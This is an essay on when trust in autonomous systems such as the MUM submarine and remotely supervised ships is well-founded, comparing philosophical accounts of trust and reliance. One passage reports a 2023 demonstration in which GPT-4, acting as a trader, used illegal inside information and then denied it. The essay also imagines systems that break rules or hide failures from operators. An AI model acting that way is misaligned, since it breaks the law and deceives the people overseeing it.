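# When trust in an autonomous system is well-founded

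## What it means to trust a machine with a task

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task and makes choices within it without step-by-step human direction. Some ships, road vehicles and software agents are autonomous. People who hand a task to such a system give up some control over how it is done, so they have to trust the system to some degree. They may do so for good reasons, bad reasons, or none they can name, and philosophers and engineers have written extensively about what the good reasons would be.

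The Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM) is a large uncrewed submarine that a German consortium is developing for civilian work. *From Emergence to Acceptance* (Schmitz, 2025) lists its uses as offshore energy, marine research and deep-sea mining. *MUM*, by the builder thyssenkrupp Marine Systems, describes a vehicle made of modules the size of ten- or twenty-foot shipping containers. Some hold what the vehicle needs to run, including hydrogen fuel cells, and others carry mission equipment, such as a drill for soil samples. The demonstrator measures 25 metres by 7. The builder, now called TKMS, reports that the design has approval in principle from DNV, which sets and checks technical rules for ships (TKMS, 2026). According to the company, a first voyage and a demonstration test were planned before the end of 2026.

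One of the missions that researchers most want from MUM, an autonomous submarine, is to explore uncharted waters under the Arctic ice, where it would take measurements, locate hydrothermal vents and record the life around them (Schmitz and Braun, 2025, *Trust your MUM*). Under ice, a submarine cannot send up a buoy to communicate by satellite as it can in open water, so its operators can neither watch it continuously nor steer it. A cable would restore their control, but existing cabled vehicles cannot go where MUM is meant to go. One prospective operator whom Schmitz and Braun interviewed said that when a vehicle passes out of range, "I can no longer intervene", and then added, "But that's my decision."

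He therefore has to judge before launch everything he would otherwise check by supervising the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who held that trust matters "before one can monitor the actions of" others. Under the ice, he can't monitor the machine until the mission ends.

The University of Gothenburg lost Ran, a seven-metre uncrewed submarine, in Antarctica in January 2024. Ran worked under glaciers on routes its team programmed in advance, without continuous contact with the research ship. The team built up each mission in stages, starting near the seabed and outside the ice. Ran completed several dives under the Thwaites Glacier, then failed to appear at the meeting point after the last planned dive of the expedition. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing, and the university's *Underwater vehicle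 gone missing under a glacier* gives no cause beyond "something unexpected". The expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, said the team had known this could happen and had even thought it a likely end for Ran. The university has ordered a successor with improved navigation and, according to its *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, "more robust decision support for emergencies".

To judge whether the team was wrong to send Ran, we would have to know not only that the vehicle was lost, but exactly what they trusted it to do and on what grounds. We would need to know the same things to judge a decision to send MUM.

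### Trustor, trustee and task

Trust in this sense is a relation between three things: a trustor, a trustee (a person or a thing), and the task the trustor trusts the trustee to do. Schmitz and Braun write this as *T*(*A*₁, *A*₂, *Φ*), where *A*₁ is the operator, *A*₂ is the submarine and *Φ* is the task.

People also speak of trust with no task attached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter, but one may also simply trust the neighbour. Most philosophers treat the three-place form, in which one person trusts another to do something, as basic and derive the other from it. For Katherine Hawley, simply trusting someone amounts to relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. Others disagree. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its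 mother without having any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, arguing that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as a relation between the two of them and some third thing.

Whether or not infants and lovers trust without a particular task in mind, trust in a machine needs the three-place form: an operator trusts a machine with a task. Engineers design a machine for certain jobs and test it in certain circumstances, so good performance in one job may be little evidence of good performance in another. MUM, for example, can sail on the surface as well as below it. An operator might have good reason to trust it beneath empty ice but none to trust it across a busy strait, where it would have to avoid fishing boats. The description of the task therefore has to include conditions such as the season, the thickness of the ice and the meeting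 point to which MUM must return. An operator who trusts MUM without specifying the task has no way to notice that the job has changed.

Schmitz and Braun add that the relation between trustor and trustee is not symmetric, reflexive or transitive. A symmetric relation holds in both directions whenever it holds in one. But a patient can trust a surgeon to take out an appendix without the surgeon trusting the patient to do the same, and an operator can trust MUM even if MUM has no attitude towards her. A reflexive relation holds between everyone and themselves. An operator who sends a submarine because she could not do the survey herself is a counterexample. Mutual trust and self-trust are still possible, but trust in someone else does not imply either.

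The failure of transitivity causes more trouble in practice. If trust were transitive, A would trust C with a task whenever A trusted B with it and B trusted C with it. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) observes that people frequently assume this. The paper is about cryptography, where one party's keys are used to vouch for another's. But A may never have heard of C, and even if she has, B may be excellent at the task and a poor judge of who else is. MUM has a modular design, and its builder invites third parties to supply modules. Suppose an operator trusts the builder to make a sound hull, and the builder trusts some supplier's sonar. Before she can trust the sonar, the operator needs evidence about the sonar itself or evidence that the builder chooses suppliers well, which is a different task from making hulls.

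*Normative trust as an equivalence relation* disputes this, arguing that the trust people *ought* to have is transitive. If you trust me with a job and discover that I have subcontracted part of it to someone you distrust, you will probably stop trusting me. That seems right, but it only requires an operator to be consistent, which she can do either by coming to trust the subcontractor or by ceasing to trust the contractor. It doesn't justify trusting the subcontractor simply because she trusts the contractor. The paper also holds that people ought to trust themselves, which is plausible as a general stance but false for many particular tasks, such as navigating under ice. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* is closer to Schmitz and Braun's view. It treats symmetry, reflexivity and transitivity as properties that a network of people can approach by extending and enriching the trust between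 its members.

### Reliance, felt trust and well-founded trust

To rely on something happening is to act on the supposition that it will. On Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, reliance requires only planning around an event, so a person can rely on it while doubting that it will happen. For example, a support ship's captain who sails to the meeting point at the agreed time relies on MUM to be there, even if she thinks it probably won't be and has prepared a search plan.

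Felt trust is the operator's confidence in the system, whatever caused it. It can exist without any reliance, as when a marine biologist thinks MUM is a marvel but cannot afford a mission. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude is. Some think it is a belief that the trustee will do the job, while Karen Jones thinks it is a kind of optimism that may lead to such a belief but does not require it. Many also hold that real trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal, and so they dispute whether anyone can trust a machine at all. These differences matter less to the operator at the launch ramp than the fact that belief and optimism can both be strong even when the submarine is bad.

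Some reasons for trusting people do not apply to machines. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors because trust keeps her calm, whatever she knows about their skill. Parents lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. Trusting MUM might likewise help an operator sleep better, but it does not make the submarine navigate any better.

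Schmitz and Braun call trust *unfounded* when a person gives it without rational justification. *Well-founded* trust requires the trustor to track properties of the trustee that give sufficient reason for the trust, which together make up the trustee's trustworthiness. Schmitz and Braun argue that raising unfounded trust in a system would not benefit its makers in the long run, since a system that does not deserve trust will eventually fail its users.

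Well-founded trust requires two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates under the heading of *warranted* trust. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trustee is in fact trustworthy. According to the encyclopedia, justified trust minimises the danger of trusting and well-grounded trust eliminates it. The second claim is too strong for machines. A trustworthy submarine is one that gives sufficient reason to trust it with the task, and if the task is a dive with a known chance of loss, some trustworthy submarines will be lost.

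This is why Ran's disappearance alone is little evidence of whether trust in it was well-founded. On J. Adam Carter's account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to archery, trust succeeds if the trustee takes care of the task and fails if it does not. If Ran's task on that last dive was to return to the meeting point, trust in it failed. But an archer can shoot well and miss because of a gust of wind, or shoot badly and still hit.

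### Four operators

Suppose that four operators each send a submarine like MUM under the ice, all equally confident that it will finish its survey and return.

Ines has read the records of forty earlier dives and paid an independent engineer to review the test reports. All of this evidence suggests that the submarine is sound. But it has a seal that cracks in water slightly colder than any the makers tested it in, and the water on her route is that cold. Her trust is rational given her evidence, even though the submarine is not trustworthy.

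Jonas has read nothing about his submarine and trusts it because he likes the look of the hull. The submarine happens to be superb, with no flaw that matters on this mission. It is trustworthy, but Jonas has no reason to think so.

Mara has been as careful as Ines, and her submarine is as good as Jonas's, but a clerk sent her the wrong file. The excellent record that convinced her belongs to a sister vessel, and she had no way of suspecting this. Her trust is justified and well-grounded, but these two facts are unrelated. If her own submarine had been unreliable, she would have received the same file and launched just as readily.

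Tom has the right file. Before every mission, he also sends his submarine on a short trial at the edge of the ice and compares its estimate of its position with the true one. If the error exceeds a limit he set beforehand, he calls off the mission. If the navigation had got worse since the last voyage, he would have found out and not gone ahead.

Tom's trust tracks the system's trustworthiness, meaning that it would change if the trustworthiness did. Mara's trust lacks this property, even though her evidence and her submarine are both good. Tracking is a matter of degree. Tom's trial would reveal faults in the navigation but not a faulty seal like the one on Ines's vehicle, while Ines would have noticed many faults other than that one. How many kinds of fault a person's trust must be sensitive to depends on the task and on what could go wrong in it. Epistemologists disagree about whether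 Tom must be able to state his grounds or whether it is enough that a reliable process produced his confidence.

Nearly all the work of establishing trust in the submarine MUM has to happen before launch. Its condition may change while it is under the ice, and the operator cannot adjust their trust to match until it comes out again.

### An operator ashore

Operators with a live link have more information, but also more ways to make mistakes. For example, an operator in a control room on the coast might supervise a cargo ship on its regular route across the North Sea. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, calls a vessel that can operate with some independence from people a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. This ship's collision-avoidance system detects other vessels by radar, by camera and by the identification signals that most ships broadcast,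 then changes course or speed to keep clear of them under the international rules. The operator's screen shows the ship, the vessels the system has detected and the manoeuvre it is about to make. She can take over if the link holds and she sees the need in time.

She is the trustor, and the collision-avoidance system is the trustee. The task is to keep the ship clear of other traffic on this route, in the weather and visibility the makers specified and tested the system for. It does not include looking after the engine, and it may not include thick fog. She relies on the system each time she turns to another screen and leaves the ship to it. Her felt trust has grown so much over two hundred quiet crossings that she now seldom looks at the camera picture.

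Whether that trust is well-founded depends on what she would do if the system got worse. Suppose salt builds up on the camera lens, and the system begins to miss small wooden boats, which give only a faint radar echo and often broadcast no signal. Her screen looks normal because the missed boats don't appear on it. If she would carry on as before, her trust didn't depend on how well the system could spot such boats, even on the crossings when the lens was clean.

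## Deciding whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that the operator ashore only relied on her ship, as she might rely on a shelf to hold up a vase, and never trusted it. In their view, trust is something richer that people give to one another. If they are right, she should ask whether the ship is reliable, because it makes no sense to ask whether her trust was well-founded.

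Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance because people often rely on each other without trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar, Stan, who has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month. Stan plans his burglary around her habits, so he relies on her to keep to them. But it would be odd to say he trusts her the way a man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. Katherine Hawley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", but philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

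To compare their answers, suppose the operator's ship has a navigation system that works out the ship's position from satellite signals, radar and charts and steers it along a planned route. The last few miles before port run through a narrow channel between sandbanks. On some nights the system steers the ship in, and on others a harbour pilot called Anders steers it remotely from the chair next to the operator's. Anders and the system have equally good records. If the operator can trust Anders but only rely on the system, she must be able to expect something of him that she can't expect of it.

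### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier holds that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. This would explain why we feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. If Anders falls asleep and runs the ship aground, the operator may feel that he did not care enough about her or her cargo to stay awake. The navigation system never cared about either, so a grounding could not show that it had stopped caring, and on Baier's account the operator can only rely on it, not trust it.

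But goodwill may be the wrong test even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we seem to trust strangers without assuming they feel goodwill towards us. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Karen Jones at first added the condition that the trustor must also expect the trustee to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later dropped goodwill, because defining it broadly enough to cover every case made it mean little more than having some positive motive.

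She kept the idea of responding to someone who is counting on you in her 2012 definition, which Donati (2024) quotes in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. On this definition, a trustworthy person is competent in some domain and would treat the fact that another person is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what that person expects. If the operator tells Anders that she has to leave the room and is counting on him, he may take extra care. The navigation system would steer the same course whether she stayed or left. Its engineers could change this by having it detect an empty chair and keep further from the sandbanks. Much of the case against trusting machines depends on whether the system would then be treating her dependence as a reason or just using one more sensor.

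Russell Hardin identifies the extra factor as self-interest. On his account, Anders is trustworthy if he makes the operator's interests part of his own because he wants their relationship to continue, perhaps so that she will hire him again. The navigation system has no such motive. Hardin wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to find out what his interests were and serve them.

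Hardin may not be entitled to this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. He has a motive to keep the relationship going and to look after most of their interests, so he seems to pass Hardin's test, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he treats them well. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness. If so, an automaton that dependably served the operator's interests would give her everything that Anders's self-interest does.

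Richard Holton distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the trustor's attitude. He thinks that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", in which we are ready to resent, forgive or be grateful for what they do. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, retells Holton's story of a shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief in charge of the till. She is not sure that he won't steal, but she treats him as worthy of trust. An operator who swears at her navigation screen may be taking something like this stance towards a machine. Holton thinks the stance is out of place towards machines, because when a machine fails we should feel only disappointment.

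On Hawley's own account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The account requires no particular motive or feeling. You can demand an apology from a friend who agreed to look after your vase and carelessly broke it, but not from a shelf that collapsed under it. Anders took on a commitment when he accepted the job. The navigation system made no commitment, but its manufacturer may have. If the manufacturer promised in the sales contract that positions would be accurate to within ten metres, the operator can trust the company to have supplied a system that accurate, and she can complain to the company if it has not.

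### The case that machines can only be relied on

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, Hatherley, and Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, all conclude that trust in AI is a mistake. Their arguments differ in detail but have a common form:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect something further of them: a motive that concerns the trustor, responsibility for what they do, or a response to being trusted.
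2. AI systems cannot supply any of these.
3. So people can rely on AI systems, but if they trust them, their trust is misplaced.

Ryan breaks trust into five parts: confidence that the trustee will do the task, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and an expectation about its motives. He grants that AI can satisfy the first three. The operator can be confident that her navigation system will do its task, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to what it does in the channel. But he holds that it cannot betray her, because it has no feelings about her and bears no responsibility for what it does.

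Some theorists treat trust as a favourable prediction about what someone will do, which Ryan calls the rational account. On this view, confidence, competence and vulnerability could be enough for trust. Ryan argues that these theorists are describing reliance. He notes that people negotiate amnesties and peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before. He also cites Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about who is reliable, but may still differ about whom to trust. These examples show that people can trust without a favourable prediction, but to rule out trust in machines Ryan would have to show that such a prediction never amounts to trust, which the examples don't establish.

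Hatherley puts more weight on responsibility. He argues that if an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it would be misguided to blame the system, and we would instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. He adds that a patient's trust obliges a clinician to do what she is trusted to do, while trusting an AI system creates obligations for "seemingly anyone but the AI system".

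Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, denies that trust creates obligations. In his counterexample, a Jehovah's Witness called Smith will survive surgery only if he receives blood from his daughter. He refuses, and trusts his clinician not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion could save him. The clinician accepts this trust and stays silent, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Smith's trust gave the clinician a moral obligation to keep quiet. Even if Mainz is right, Hatherley can give up the claim that trust creates obligations and keep most of his argument. Anders has a duty to steer carefully because he took the job, whether or not the operator trusts him. Unlike the navigation system, Anders can have duties and deserve blame for neglecting them, wherever the duties come from.

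According to Al, trust helps people deal with the vulnerability that comes from having to depend on each other. It helps because the person we depend on can take our dependence into account, whereas the weather can't. Critics had objected that we trust institutions and animals, so we could trust AI too. Al replies that institutions and animals can respond to trust, but narrow AI, meaning AI built for limited tasks, cannot. Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, reports that Al accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this reasoning, which is that an owner's trust in a guide dog is misplaced too if the dog only carries out its training and does not respond to the owner's needs.

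This argument depends on what machines can do, and that has changed. Pope describes a 2023 demonstration in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had the language model GPT-4 act as an automated stock trader. Human participants told the model that the company had been through difficult months. One passed on inside information about a merger and warned that using it was illegal. The model at first traded only on public information. After another participant said the company was counting on it, the model used the inside information and later denied having done so. Pope concludes that trust in AI may be possible even if trust requires responsiveness, though he leaves open whether it would be wise.

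The model's behaviour did change when someone told it that people were counting on it. This does not show that anything mattered to the model, and Ryan would say that nothing did, because he thinks an agent that feels nothing cannot care. The demonstration also gives a reason to doubt that an operator needs a system to be responsive in this way. A navigation system that responded to her dependence by cutting through a closed area to arrive on time, and then hid this from her, would be worse than one that did not respond to her dependence at all.

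### Kinds of trust that machines might receive

*Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) starts from the fact that people get angry with machines. If the operator had merely predicted that the navigation system would probably keep to the channel, a grounding would not contradict her prediction, and she should be puzzled or curious about the cause rather than angry. Nickel thinks her anger shows that she also believed the system was *supposed* to keep to the channel. He calls this normative expectation an attitude of entitlement. We have no such expectation of a coin that lands tails when we have bet on heads, but we may have it of a coin that a vending machine fails to recognise, because coins are meant to work in vending machines.

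Anger alone proves little, because people also get angry with rain. But a navigation system, unlike rain, has a function, which gives "supposed to" a meaning that doesn't depend on the operator's mood. Donati reports that Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp also derive a machine's obligations from its function. Nickel holds that this kind of trust can justify anger and frustration where nobody has a duty and blame would be out of place, as when a baker relies on her own memory to finish the bread tomorrow and then forgets. He does not conclude that we may blame machines, so he and Ryan agree about blame but disagree about whether trust requires it.

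C. Thi Nguyen proposes that trusting something means taking an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold and puts her weight on it. Nobody has time to keep every such question open, so we settle many and resist reopening them. In Nguyen's view, this lets us make other people and objects part of our agency. Someone who trusts the calendar on her phone uses it much as she uses her memory, and its failure can shock her as a lapse of memory would. He thinks this explains why people can feel betrayed by objects that have no will.

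This fits the operator who has seen two hundred quiet crossings and now seldom looks at the camera picture. By Nguyen's standard she trusts the ship fully because she no longer questions it, which is also why her trust is dangerous. An unquestioning attitude can still be well-founded if someone asked the questions at the right time. Tom tested his submarine at the edge of the ice and then stopped asking, since he couldn't act on the answer until the submarine came back. The operator ashore can still act on the answer, so she has less excuse to stop asking.

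Ramón Alvarado suggests that if AI deserves trust at all, it deserves only epistemic trust, the kind we give to a source of knowledge. AI systems are largely tools for finding things out, and we can trust a source to inform us without expecting goodwill from it. This account works well for the part of the navigation system that estimates the ship's position, but less well for the part that steers. Suppose the system always estimates the ship's position correctly, but saves fuel by steering so close to fishing boats that the ship's wake damages their nets. The operator would have grounds for complaint even though nothing the system reported was false. Donati reports a similar objection from Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, who say that purely epistemic accounts leave out fairness and respect for human autonomy.

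Donati places autonomous systems somewhere between people and inanimate objects. She thinks we cannot equate a driverless car swerving towards one pedestrian rather than another with a bookshelf collapsing, because the car has made a choice of great moral importance. High stakes alone would not separate the two, since a badly built dam can kill more people than a car. She also distinguishes autonomous weapons from landmines, on the grounds that an autonomous weapon assesses the situation and decides whether to attack, while a mine does not. The difference seems to be that we leave a decision to the machine. Nickel has since taken up this idea, and according to *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he now understands trust in medical AI as "giving discretionary authority". The operator gives the navigation system such authority when she lets it alter course without asking her, but she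 gives the shelf no such authority.

Schmitz and Braun also argue from what autonomous systems do. They model trust in machines on trust between two agents because of the "action-like nature" of how machines work. They leave open whether AI systems truly act, but argue that the effects are close enough to those of human action for us to apply similar ethical standards. They add that many writers see trust as a precondition for cooperation, and that some of the potential operators they interviewed expected to work with the submarine rather than just use it.

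If two pilots have the same effects, it is reasonable to hold them to the same standard of navigation, so the port can require the system to keep as far from the sandbanks as Anders does. It is harder to justify similar blame on the basis of similar effects. If Anders ran aground, the effects on the ship could be identical whether he was drunk or had a stroke, but we would blame him only if he was drunk. The argument therefore supports applying the standards of trust to machines, but it does not settle Holton's question of whether something that is not a person can betray us.

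Perhaps we don't have to choose a single account of trust. Simpson argues that people take a root notion of trust and apply it in new situations, so there are many forms of trust and no strict rules about what counts. Pope agrees that there are many forms, and thinks they have in common that each disposes people to rely on someone or something. A carpenter chooses her "trusty" old hammer over an unfamiliar one because years of use have disposed her to rely on it. She would be wrong to think that the hammer wished her well, but Pope thinks this would only show that one form of trust does not apply to hammers. He says that anyone who insists her confidence cannot be trust because it is really reliance is assuming the point in dispute.

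Al objects that if trust is only a disposition to rely, we could trust trees and bridges. Pope accepts that people can have some forms of trust in artifacts, and distinguishes trust from reliance by cases in which people rely on something because they have no choice. He also draws on work by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, who describe trust in AI as incremental. In *simple* trust, the operator is willing to rely on the system to achieve some goal and doesn't plan to gather more information about whether it can. In *reflective* trust, she believes the system is trustworthy for the task. *Paradigmatic* trust combines the two. All three can apply to a navigation system.

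Pluralism seems to fit this dispute best, because the two sides agree on so much. Ryan and Nickel could agree that the operator is confident in the navigation system and depends on it, that it bears her no goodwill, and that blaming it would be a mistake. They disagree mostly about what the word "trust" should require. Some practical questions, though, depend on the facts themselves.

### What the answer changes in practice

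We need evidence about a machine's performance whether we trust it or only rely on it. Mainz compares people who complain that medical AI isn't trustworthy to the owner of a vintage sports car who complains that it doesn't return his love. He argues that we mostly care whether the AI's outputs are accurate and its performance consistent, though he grants that biases matter too. Ryan wants to replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but the operator who takes his advice still has to find out how often the system misjudges its position by more than the width of the channel allows. One of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees also tied his trust to performance, saying that if a technology makes a mistake once a week, "then that shatters trust."

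Anyone who agrees with Ryan can therefore replace "trust" with "confidence" in Schmitz and Braun's definition of well-founded trust and leave the rest unchanged.

Betrayal and blame do depend on what kind of thing the trustee is. After a grounding, the operator can ask Anders to explain himself and apologise, and he may feel ashamed and resolve to do better. She can ask for the system's logs and have someone repair it, but a printed apology from it would be worth nothing to her. Any blame for the system's failure must go to people, whether those who designed or maintained it, the owner who chose it for this channel, or the operator herself.

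Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI makes it easier for the people responsible for these systems to escape blame. He discusses Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does, and replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its vehicle made its own decisions. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that we must stop speaking of trust in machines. On Nickel's account, the operator's sense that the system was supposed to keep to the channel can help justify a demand that the manufacturer compensate her. It would take experiments to find out whether people who say they trust a machine blame its makers less.

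An operator can settle in advance who will answer for a failure. Schmitz and Braun think that trustworthy systems can help clarify this, but that part of the problem is legal. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone would accept responsibility for a machine without having complete control over it. An operator who sends a submarine under the ice doesn't have complete control over it, and she can't share the blame with it if it fails.

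Nickel thinks that trust in a machine cannot be only trust in the people who made it, even if machines cannot be blamed. He considers that view in the case of a bridge, where the real object of trust would be the people who build and maintain it. But when he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee makes it fire. We can trust something to perform in some way only if we could rely on that same thing to perform in that way, so he trusts the car itself to start.

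He is right about the ignition, but the operator also relies on the makers. She relies on the navigation system to follow the channel tonight, and on its manufacturer to have tested it honestly and to warn her about any faults that turn up. Ryan makes the same distinction about the auction site eBay, whose users rely on the website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud. A company can make commitments and respond to customers who count on it. One of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees wanted to be able to call the team that designed the submarine at any hour. The theories of Baier, Hardin, Jones and Hawley become useful again here, because whether the manufacturer would tell the operator about a fault if doing so cost it sales depends partly on its motives and commitments, and she can't find that out by watching the ship.

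The difference between people and machines also affects how freely the operator can check them. Simpson imagines asking a stranger the way to the station, thanking her, and then asking the next person. This would be a slight, because trusting people expresses respect for them and withholding trust can express disrespect. If the operator compares every turn that Anders makes with the radar, he may take offence, so she may reasonably check him less often to preserve their working relationship. She has no such reason to limit her checks of the navigation system, and can compare its position with the radar every minute of the crossing if she has the time and attention.

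## Stating what a system must be like to deserve trust

An operator who checks the navigation system's position against the radar every minute needs to know how large a difference should worry her. An error of thirty metres hardly matters in the open sea but could put the ship on a sandbank in the channel. Before she can find out whether a system deserves her trust, she has to decide what it must be like to deserve it for this task and in these waters.

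### Reliability, competence and normative backing

Schmitz and Braun break trustworthiness into three properties: reliability, competence at the task, and an appropriate "normative backing" for performing it.

They use "reliability" to mean only the disposition to perform the tasks that people entrust to the system. A reliable machine in the usual sense also does its job properly, so their version is called *narrow reliability* here. Competence is the ability to do the task well. A worker can have either one without the other. He might always do the job but do it badly, or do it well but only on the days he turns up.

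Schmitz and Braun use chatbots to illustrate the difference between narrow reliability and competence. A language model hallucinates when it presents something with no basis in reality as fact. Someone who asks a chatbot for the tide times at a small harbour will always get an answer, so its narrow reliability is high, but its competence is low because the times may be invented.

The people Schmitz and Braun interviewed called a machine reliable if it seldom made mistakes, which Schmitz and Braun would count as competence. They note the mismatch but think it harmless, since a trustworthy system needs a low error rate whatever we call it. They don't quite keep to their own definition of reliability either. They say that backup parts and emergency procedures improve reliability, especially if we measure it as a probability of accidents, but a ship can have an accident by doing its task badly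 as well as by not doing it.

The distinction still matters because increasing a system's reliability in the narrow sense can make it less trustworthy. A chatbot that refused to give tide times when it had no source for them would perform its task less often, but a sailor would have more reason to trust it. Likewise, when spray covers the camera, the collision-avoidance system on the operator's ship could keep choosing manoeuvres or warn her that it can no longer see well enough. Schmitz and Braun suggest that competence might include this kind of self-assessment, with MUM reporting its confidence and which tasks its operators can reasonably give it. Whether the warning counts as a failure depends on how the operator has described the task. If the task is to keep clear of other vessels or tell her in good time that it can't, a timely warning is part of the task.

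A system has normative backing if it performs the task in line with the trustor's aims and interests. Schmitz and Braun imagine a ship that does its work reliably and competently but mainly serves its parent company, for instance by harvesting users' data without permission or trying to shield the company from legal liability. Suppose a collision-avoidance system switched itself off two seconds before any collision it could not prevent, so that the log showed a human in command. It might prevent as many collisions as any competing system, so a test that only counted collisions would not reveal the problem.

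The trustor's aims can't be the whole standard, though. A smuggler might want a ship that stops broadcasting its identity when a patrol boat comes near. Schmitz and Braun insist that systems must obey the law regardless, and add that this should make them more trustworthy to trustors "without nefarious aims". That seems right, but it means a ship could deserve the smuggler's trust and nobody else's. Most of the people a ship might run down never chose to rely on it, and anyone specifying what the ship must be like has to decide how much those people's interests count.

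### What prospective operators asked for

Between November 2022 and March 2023, Schmitz and Braun interviewed 21 people who might one day work with MUM. Their fields included ship safety, marine research, offshore energy, and teaching and simulation. One of the open questions asked for three things that were fundamental to the person's trust in a technology, then in a technology from their own field, then in MUM. Schmitz and Braun grouped the answers into themes and the themes into broader dimensions. They stress that the sample was small and not representative. MUM was also still in development, so what the interviewees said they would want from it may differ from what they would want after using it for a season.

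Schmitz and Braun found five themes under trustworthiness. *Explainability* concerned particular decisions. One interviewee said that a person who is meant to stay in charge should be able to understand how the system reached its decision. *Transparency* was broader. An operator should know the vessel "by heart", including its weak points, and one person wanted MUM to announce its plan for the day, along with the weather and the reasons the plan was expected to succeed. *Redundancy* meant having two or three of each of the most important parts, such as propulsion, navigation and sensors, because nobody on board can repair them. One interviewee added that a fault must not make the system abort everything and that the system should be able to keep itself in a safe state.

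For the interviewees, *reliability* in the ordinary sense covered precise sensors, obedience to traffic rules and a supplier with a good reputation. One interviewee pointed out that a two-second delay in a canal could be enough to cause a collision. Under *competence*, people asked for demonstrations, randomised tests, long-term studies and parts already proven in other vehicles.

This list mixes features that make a submarine trustworthy with ways to find out whether it is. A second propulsion unit makes MUM better at getting home, while a randomised test gives the operator evidence about MUM without improving it. Schmitz and Braun treat explainability and transparency like the test, as ways for an operator to track the three properties. An operator may well insist on both, but a submarine that explains every decision clearly could still make bad decisions.

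Schmitz and Braun take normative backing from the philosophical literature, and it is not one of the five themes. The interviewees came closest to it when they talked about other people at sea. They wanted MUM to be predictable to nearby vessels and to warn them in an emergency, and one asked how it would handle the duty to rescue. Another said that good seamanship had no hard values and was more like asking, "How would I feel if I were in their situation?"

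Many interviewees wanted both autonomy and control. One wanted an operator to be able to override the system even if doing so destroyed it, as a captain today may run an engine without oil pressure to avoid a collision. Another replied, in effect, that anyone who wants to intervene constantly should buy a vehicle with a cable. The man who said that sending MUM out of range was his own decision also wanted an emergency stop button that would work at any level of autonomy. Such a button can't work under the ice, but he still felt in control because he had chosen to launch the vehicle.

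Schmitz and Braun conclude from their interviews that people were more willing to hand over control when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they could not actually intervene. Some interviewees felt the reverse and regarded even a warning from the system as interference with their decisions. The finding is plausible, but it rests on a few comments, and nobody tested whether changing people's sense of control changes their willingness to delegate.

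A sense of control may increase an operator's trust in an autonomous ship without making the ship more trustworthy. A stop button wired to nothing would give her the same sense of control as a real one until she pressed it. She should require that the ship stop within a stated time of her pressing the button whenever the link to the ship is working.

### Obligations that come from functions

Governments and companies have published many lists of properties that trustworthy AI must have, such as safety, fairness, explainability and robustness. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) object that these lists don't explain why some properties belong on them and others don't. Without an explanation, a list that fits familiar systems may mislead us about unfamiliar ones. They also want an account that doesn't require machines to have goodwill or good character, since we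 can already ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without settling whether it has a mind.

On this account, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. A system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if its disposition to meet its obligations to do that task is as strong as it could be. The closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. A disposition differs from a record, since the collision-avoidance system may have crossed two hundred times without hitting a wooden boat either because it steers clear of them or because it never met one.

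People also call a system trustworthy without naming a task. According to Simion and Kelp, this is true if the system comes close enough to the maximum on all the tasks that matter. The context in which someone says it determines which tasks matter, which they call *breadth*, and how close is close enough, which they call *depth*. Patients who call a doctor trustworthy may have different tasks in mind than the hospital's stakeholders do. Similarly, an engineer and a harbour master could disagree about whether a ship is trustworthy because the engineer is thinking about its fuel pumps and the harbour master about its steering. The required depth can vary too. A ship that drifts ten metres off its route once a night may be trustworthy enough for the open sea but not for the channel.

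To explain how a machine can have obligations, Simion and Kelp derive them from its functions, which they divide into two kinds.

A *design function* comes from the designer's intentions, so an invention that never worked as intended still has one.

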